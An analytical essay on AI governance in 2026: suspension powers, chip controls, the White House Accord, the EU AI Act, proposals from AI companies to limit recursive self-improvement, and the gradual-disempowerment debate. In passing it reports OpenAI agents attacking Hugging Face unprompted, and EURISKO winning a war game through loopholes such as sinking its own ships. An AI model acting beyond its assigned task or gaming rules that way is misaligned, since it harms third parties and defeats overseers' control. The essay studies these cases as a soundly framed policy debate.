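In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the government should have the power to block AI models that present unacceptable risks. President Donald Trump had just signed an order that gave officials access to new models only if the developers agreed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block* reports. But in the same month, the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's newest models, then reversed the decision within weeks.

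The suspension is the clearest recent case of a government halting something in AI. Officials only had to give an order to one identifiable American company, without waiting for Congress or understanding how the models worked. But an order that stops customers from using a model still allows its developer to train the next one and rival companies to serve those customers.

An improvised power is also easy to misuse. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, calls it a serious problem when the government acts against a developer without due process, using powers that were not designed for advanced AI. An official who can suspend a model without a hearing might do so because the model is dangerous or because the company has annoyed the president. If outsiders cannot tell which, other developers will learn little from the suspension about how to behave.

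When the companies asked for a slowdown in September, the administration declined to impose one. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said industries can regulate themselves. Vice President JD Vance told the companies, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Vance was right that each company can stop its own work, but his advice doesn't address the companies' argument, which is that a rival would carry on.

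Senator John Kennedy proposed requiring a kill switch in every AI model. This would let a company stop a system it otherwise could not, but someone would still have to decide to use the switch. OpenAI could already have stopped its agents on 27 June, and its staff let the test continue.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so the penalty *p* for ignoring it is 0, apart from embarrassment. It could still help if it let the companies see whether their rivals were being careful, since the repeated game needs no authority as long as each player can see what the other does. But two months after OpenAI and its main American competitors signed, OpenAI's leaders wrote that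 they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

The European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

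For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Whether this exceeds 1 in the game depends on what continuing is worth. If continuing would raise turnover by 10%, or €4 billion, and half of that were profit, the company would do better to pay the fine. Losing all its European customers would be a much stronger deterrent.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. A developer that meets these requirements can continue as fast as it likes. The European Commission can therefore limit how companies develop models, but it affects their pace only indirectly. A company can also respond by delaying its release in Europe. In 2024, Meta said it would keep a new Llama model out of the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, and it went on developing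 the model for other countries.

### Chips and downloadable models

An authority that wanted to slow every developer at once could try to control their computers. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use too much electricity to hide easily. Officials can count chips and block their sale, but they can't do either with an idea or a piece of software. The chip supply also depended on very few companies in 2024. Nvidia designed most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan made them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine that TSMC needed to produce its most advanced ones.

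The supply of AI chips remains concentrated, although Google and Amazon now design many of their own. The United States has used this concentration against China since October 2022 by limiting which chips companies may sell there. Nvidia assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres in its August 2026 sales forecast, according to HotHardware.

Chip controls have not halted Chinese development. If Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, the controls may have helped keep them there, but nobody knows how far behind they would be without controls. Smuggling and renting computers abroad weaken the restrictions, and Chinese engineers have had a strong reason to do more with fewer chips. Amodei wants Congress to tighten the controls by passing the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

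The American government could use the same choke point to slow American companies, for example by limiting how many chips each may use for training. It has chosen not to, even though the largest American developers are easier to find and inspect than a smuggler in a third country. A worldwide limit would be harder, since it would need the agreement of the Netherlands, Taiwan and eventually China.

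A fixed limit on chips also weakens over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 5,000 in eight months and 1,250 in two years. Within a year, an inspector who watched only data centres with more than 5,000 chips would miss such a project.

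Open-weight models make it harder to halt an activity. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall the copies people make, and running them takes far fewer chips than training the model did. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. If the gap is nine months, a company that withholds a model because it is too good at breaking into computers gives everyone else about nine months to repair their software before a similar model is free to download.

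That time is valuable, but it runs out unless someone also restrains the developers of open-weight models. Those developers also need chips for training, so chip controls may extend it. The controls act on models that have not been trained yet, much as the ozone treaty acted on CFCs that had not been made yet. Unlike existing CFCs, however, models that have already been released can be copied.

### The calls of 30 November

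On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for limits on their own industry. The same day, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. VandeHei and Allen note that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

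In his new essay, Amodei asks Congress for risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without adequate safeguards. He also proposes slowing recursive self-improvement by making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's own rule is similar, but its wait is 14 days and it exempts safety work.

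The waiting period sets a limit that a regulator can calculate without understanding the models. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year in which each model helps to build its successor. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait 26. But the wait does not limit how much each generation improves, so four large improvements could still add up to more than 26 small ones. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody used the new model for research during the wait, and such use might be as simple as an engineer asking it to fix some code.

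Under OpenAI's proposal, society would limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The memo suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure that is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the next two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity over those words is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

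A limit based on perplexity would be vulnerable to Goodhart's law. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company at the limit could use those techniques to make its models more capable without changing its score. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, but it calculated them with internal software, so outsiders cannot check them. The memo also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

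### Whether the companies want protection from rivals

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but start-ups cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on smaller companies. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $50 million.

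Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would apply its strictest duties only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years, according to FAI, a think tank. No start-up comes close to those figures. But such an exemption also covers small models that anyone can download and alter, which worry many safety advocates. Raising the threshold would weaken Sacks's objection but leave more activity outside the law.

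Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have followed the regulations. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. But Anthropic would gain from any rule that held back a faster competitor, and now that it is a listed company, its shareholders would notice the benefit.

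The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) accepts that suspicion of AI companies' motives is natural, but notes that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power. An industry can benefit from rules that also protect everyone else. Careful airlines, for example, gain when regulators ground a careless one. The companies' motives matter more in settling details, such as who sets the thresholds and who chooses the auditor, than in deciding whether there should be a limit.

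Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, who says that Amodei has thought a great deal about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The Commerce Department's suspension lends this objection some support. But it supports using hearings, published reasons and courts, which restrain officials who regulate other industries, more than it supports leaving the power with company executives, whom the public cannot vote out either.

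Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A ban would avoid arguments about how fast development should go, but it would still need a test for when a model has become too capable. Like any halt, it would also have to apply to everyone involved, including developers abroad.

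### Whether powerlessness is a myth

In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026), Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Barack Obama, describes a circle of excuses in which AI companies say only the government can slow them down, and the government says the market will set the pace. According to Rhodes, both also say they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of the race with China. The subtitle calls it a "myth" that "we can do nothing".

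OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped their own training when they wanted to, and the Commerce Department cut off access to some of the world's most advanced models without a new law. Each therefore has some power. But each of these actions left competitors free to continue, so the record does not show that any of the three could slow the whole industry alone.

Amodei combines two separate claims when he writes that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", namely that he cannot bring one about and that he would not want to. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which means that the company, at least, is able to stop. thezvi suggests separating the two claims by asking Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every developer. If he would, his objection is that others will not join in, and if he would not, the race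 with China is not his main reason for continuing.

The argument from China depends on what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to slow down, and neither side has seriously tested this. The signs so far are mixed. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. That reading is understandable, since Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's supply of chips. In the same month, though, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel could let each government learn a little more about what the other's companies are doing, though it does not slow anyone down.

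The United States could also slow its own companies somewhat without waiting for China. With a lead of six to twelve months, they would still be ahead after a three-month delay if Chinese developers did not speed up. Repeating the delay every year would use up the lead in two to four years if nothing else changed. Washington would then need either an agreement with China or a good reason to think the chip controls were holding Chinese developers back.

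## Whether human institutions can keep control as AI takes over more of their work

A company can delay training its next model by three months, but a country that has handed its tax offices, warehouses and hospitals to AI systems could not take the work back in that time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control through many such handovers, even if each one makes sense to whoever decides on it and no AI system plots against anyone.

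### Influence that comes from being needed

Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and cooperation.
2. Nothing guarantees this. Some governments serve a small elite, and some firms profit from products that harm their customers.
3. As AI does more of the work, economies, states and cultures need people less, and people lose influence over them.
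4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that earns more can spend more on lobbying, and a friendlier law then lets it earn more still.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps permanently.

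The argument depends most on whether people keep their influence once nobody needs their work. Suppose a government gets 100 units of revenue, 80 from people's wages and spending and 20 from companies that run on AI. Officials would reject a policy that brings in 5 units but cuts what people pay by a quarter, because it would cost the government 20. If people supplied only 10 of the 100 units, the same policy would cost 2.5 and still bring in 5, so officials with the same motives would now gain by adopting it.

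Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on AI instead of its citizens' work to a rentier state, which lives on income from oil or minerals and depends less on its taxpayers. Many rentier states are autocracies. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build while they still have leverage may therefore survive some loss of it. But Norway still needs its citizens to staff its schools and its army, so it is weak evidence about a state that needs them for almost nothing.

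Culture has similarly depended on people. Ideas used to spread only if people wrote them down and repeated them, which put some limit on how much they could harm the people who held them. AI systems can now produce and circulate text that no person thought worth repeating.

These systems can restrain each other, as when voters make a government regulate a polluting company. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would continue if all of the systems came to depend less on people at the same time. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has a reason to regulate them lightly, and voters who get their news from AI systems may not find out if it does.

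### Whether people ever had control

The economist Tyler Cowen calls this one of the smarter arguments he has seen, but is "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, he asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?"

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the computer scientist Edward Lee concludes that "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, and a badly made boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so the sea largely determines which designs survive. Lee thinks software develops in much the same way. Engineers supply the variations, often with little choice because their tools steer them, and users decide which ones survive.

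This is a good argument against the view that humanity has been steering technology according to a plan. It is much weaker against Kulveit and colleagues, who need only the more modest claim that economies and states have responded to what people want. Nobody is in charge of London's bread supply, but Londoners get bread because bakers want their money and need their labour. If bakers no longer wanted the money or needed the labour, Londoners would lose something important, whether or not "control" is the right word for it.

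If Lee is right, the loss may be harder to notice. An official who sets the price of bread soon finds out if shops ignore her. People who influence the food supply only by shopping and going to work get no such warning, because they aren't trying to influence it.

The claim is also too sweeping. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can be in control of one goal but not another. Lee writes that outlawing specific technology developments will not be effective, but the ozone treaty outlawed specific chemicals and worked. His own boat example also allows for regulation, because a harbour authority that inspects boats before they sail changes which designs builders copy without designing any itself. Lee accepts this sort of influence, which he calls nudging.

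His argument is more damaging to the proposed remedies. If institutions have seldom steered a technology even when people did nearly all the work, anyone who proposes relying on them to steer AI has to explain why they would do better this time.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, reaches a more reassuring conclusion in a post that distinguishes three kinds of control. In the first, a person or a guided missile pursues its own target. In the second, prices, laws and languages coordinate many people without anyone being in charge. In the third, public policy adjusts those arrangements from above, but only weakly, because policymakers know too little and have interests of their own. According to the post, AI "does not magically overcome" these limits, and machines have an off switch and only the purposes people give them.

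The point about policy gives Kulveit and colleagues more reason to worry. If an economy stays useful to people mainly because of prices and institutions, and policy is a weak tool, then policy will struggle to compensate when prices stop reflecting what people need. The point about purposes looks weaker since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. The post is still right that people had set the agents' tasks and could have switched them off.

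### Rival AIs and human resistance

Cowen expects "checks and balances forever". He points out that people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, so many people may own capable AI systems. He sees no reason why AIs in China would conspire with AIs in America. He also observes that one person has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite to exploit one person because their members collude too little.

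Gradual disempowerment can happen without a worldwide conspiracy of AI systems. Competition probably makes such a conspiracy unlikely, but it may speed up gradual disempowerment. A firm that keeps its human staff while its rivals replace theirs will have higher costs, so it has a reason to replace them too. Similarly, fierce competition between haulage companies in the early twentieth century did not keep horses in work.

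Cowen's lone individual also benefits from protections that cover everyone. An employer could easily do without any one worker, but she has a right to safe working conditions partly because employers need workers in general and workers vote. She could lose that protection if employers stopped needing almost everybody at once, even if nobody singled her out.

Wide ownership is the stronger part of Cowen's case. If ordinary people own shares in the companies that run on AI, they will have an income and some shareholder votes after their wages disappear. This works only as long as governments enforce their property rights, and it leaves open whether a government that no longer needs their work would keep enforcing them.

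In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, people drift towards disaster without noticing it or organising against it, which would be unusual in history. Jedlička expects conflict and uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. Such a break could come before the AI does, much as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

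Public alarm and calls for a slowdown in autumn 2026 give this objection some support, although no new laws had followed by the end of November.

Resistance also depends on the leverage that people stand to lose. A general strike leaves employers with 40% of their output if workers produce 60% of it, but with 95% if workers produce only 5%. People are therefore most able to resist early, when they have the least evidence that they need to. Jedlička aims to widen the range of futures that researchers consider and does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed.

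### AI as a supervisor's tool

AI could also make institutions more capable. Bar-Yam's limit on hierarchies came from how much information one person can take in, and a regulator with good AI systems can take in far more. METR has already used a language model to read transcripts that its three investigators could not have read in six days.

Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, expected AI to do well at routine financial supervision, such as checking whether banks treat clients fairly, because this work has many similar cases and plenty of data. They expected it to do badly at preventing crises. A typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a financial crisis once every 43 years. The 38 members together have about nine a decade, many at the same time and each different from the last. According to the paper, a machine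 trained on all the financial data from 1990 to 2007 would have learned nothing about the crisis that followed.

A machine can also follow its instructions too literally. For example, a supervisor might want to limit both bank losses and the number of firms refused a loan, but tell the machine only about losses.

| Policy | Bank losses | Harm from refused loans | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate limits | 10 | 5 | 15 |
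| Very strict limits | 2 | 40 | 42 |

The machine sets very strict limits, while a human supervisor would probably change her mind after hearing from angry businesses. Daníelsson and colleagues mention EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in 1981 by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of its fleet could outmanoeuvre its opponents. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again the next year through other loopholes.

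Banks can exploit an automated supervisor too. Suppose it approves loans up to a secret limit between 0 and 1,000. A bank can ask about 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Ten questions are enough to find the limit to within about one unit. This takes 20 days if a human office needs two days to answer each question, but only ten seconds if a machine answers each one in a second. Daníelsson and colleagues add that a supervisor cannot defend itself by changing its rules at random, since the law requires them to be clear and fair. It can still choose at random whom to inspect, as tax offices do.

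Banks will also have AI. If AI doubles the number of responses a supervisor can make but also doubles the number of tactics banks can use, by Ashby's law the supervisor is no better off. AI gives an authority an advantage only if the authority uses it better than the firms it supervises, which usually pay skilled staff more.

Part of the 2019 paper is out of date. It held that AI could not reason about events it had not seen, and that nobody could ask it how it would act in a hypothetical case. Current language models can reason about unseen events and answer hypothetical questions to some extent, although what an AI system says it would do is not a reliable guide to its behaviour. The paper also named the negotiation game Diplomacy as a hard case for AI, but in 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online Diplomacy league. The scarcity of past crises and the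 incentive to exploit the supervisor have not changed.

Daníelsson and colleagues wanted a kill switch for any AI in charge of important financial rules, but they saw that it would become harder to use over time, because the longer a machine runs a policy successfully, the less its operators understand how it does so. The operators may also retire without training successors, which connects this problem to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. An institution can halt its AI without unacceptable harm only if it has another way to do the work. It could test this by switching the AI off for a day every few months, a kind of practice Amazon's engineers had lacked.

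Making an authority more capable also does not ensure that people control it. In 1989, East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people to watch a population of some 16 million. Many governments could not hire that many people, and those they hired might refuse an order or talk to a journalist. An authority with enough AI would need only a small staff to do the same work. So the AI that eases Bar-Yam's problem of capacity could also remove one way that ordinary people restrain a state.

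### Governing a technology that is hard to predict

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) offers three principles for regulators who cannot forecast what AI will do. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. They should keep revising their rules as they learn, and they should act on weaker evidence when a failure could spread quickly through connected systems.

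The last principle rests on a difference in costs. Suppose a trading program may have a fault that costs 1 per firm to repair. The fault would affect one firm at first, and the number of affected firms would double each week. Suspending the program after three weeks costs 20 in lost business, plus 8 in repairs if the fault is real. Waiting ten weeks for proof costs 1,024 in repairs if the fault is real and nothing otherwise. Early suspension is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault is above about 2%. If the fault spread to only one more firm each week, waiting would cost at most 11, and early suspension would never be worth it.

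A regulator that acts on a 2% chance will be wrong 49 times out of 50. Each false alarm costs money, and people may stop taking its warnings seriously. The regulator therefore needs a good estimate of how fast a failure would spread. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with pandemics, in which early lockdowns work better than late ones. Epidemiologists can count infections and estimate how many people each patient infects, but nobody has comparable figures for AI failures. Kolt and colleagues leave applying their thresholds in particular settings to future work.

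Making rules easy to revise also makes them easy to weaken. Kolt and colleagues note that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. The European Union has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. Regulators may have learned something that justified the delay, or companies may have lobbied for it, and the principle of adaptation offers no way to tell which.

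*Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, by LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, draws on the same theory. Its co-authors include Robert Axelrod, known for his work on how cooperation evolves. The paper calls complexity "a useful heuristic" and leaves open whether it can point to specific tools. It argues for institutions that can grow quickly in response to surprises, track risks at several levels and work across borders, while preventing a few companies or countries from gaining too much power. It also supports an earlier proposal for a Global AI Observatory, a scientific body that would assess risks and record incidents, possibly through a network of regional offices.

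*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that rules based on categories of risk, such as the EU's, fail for structural reasons. In Paz's account, companies redesign their products to fit a safer category, and the harm moves somewhere regulators are not looking. The paper supports this with general reasoning about complex systems and offers no data. Banks did behave this way before 2008, when they moved loans into off-balance-sheet vehicles. But airlines have operated under detailed safety rules for decades and flying has become much safer, so the failure is not inevitable.

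Researchers could test Paz's claim. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. If many models were trained with just under that amount and few with just over it, some developers would probably be avoiding the stricter rules. Economists use the same method to detect people who keep their reported income just under a tax threshold. To show that harm had moved rather than been avoided, researchers would also have to compare incidents involving models above and below the threshold.

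Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it. Simulation can expose obvious loopholes with little effort, but the result depends on the modeller's assumptions about how companies will respond, and their response is usually what the regulator most needs to find out.

### One authority or several

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting how far AI replaces them, and strengthening democratic institutions. They recognise that limits on AI depend on international coordination, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind. AI companies face the same problem when they consider slowing down, and this problem is the main argument for a single strong authority.

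In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international agency that could inspect the most advanced AI systems, require audits and restrict their use. They compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. One agency could apply the same rules to every developer, so no company could escape them by moving abroad. It could also act quickly if its members had agreed in advance on what it may do.

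The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging for the strongest version of this idea. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. The IAEA, founded in 1957, has much narrower powers. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has still grown to nine, but many people once feared it would be higher. An institution with limited powers that most countries accept may therefore achieve more than a proposal for a powerful one that they can't agree to create.

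Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international institutions to compare centralised and fragmented AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body has more political power and avoids duplicated work, but it may be slow and brittle. They concluded that much depends on its design.

Two recent proposals deliberately divide authority. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes four layers of oversight for AI in finance. Software beside each model would block forbidden actions within milliseconds, and each firm would check its own models. Regulators would run AI agents that look for dangerous patterns across many firms, and independent auditors would check the results. The proposal spreads control over many parts because an attacker who took over a single central regulator could disable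 everything.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses, and proposes that each of the four limit the others. It stresses that this does not make AI a person. But a company might find it convenient to blame an "actor" for decisions its own managers chose to delegate, which would create another of Davies's accountability sinks.

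| Proposal | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observatory backed by LaForge and colleagues | Assess risks and record incidents | No power to restrict anyone |
| Four layers of Kurshan and colleagues | Block actions and spot patterns across firms | Covers finance only, and relies on firms' data |
| Four actors of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Divide power and let each actor check the others | Assumes a liberal democracy |
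| International agency | Inspect and restrict developers everywhere | Needs rival governments to give up some power |

Ostrom's work shows that overlapping authorities can manage a shared resource, but mostly where people can see what their neighbours take. None of these AI proposals has had a comparable trial.

Whether one authority or several would work better seems to depend on the task. If five independent inspectors each have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous model, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. But if stopping the model requires five governments to enforce a ban, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. Several authorities are therefore better at noticing a problem, while halting an activity everywhere calls for one authority or a very reliable agreement.

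Inspectors who use the same AI model are not independent, however. If they all miss whatever the model misses, five of them have little more than the 50% chance of catching a problem that one would have alone. Daníelsson and colleagues warned of a similar monoculture among banks. If 50 regulators all relied on one company's model, the system would look polycentric, but a single fault in the model could make all of them miss the same problem.
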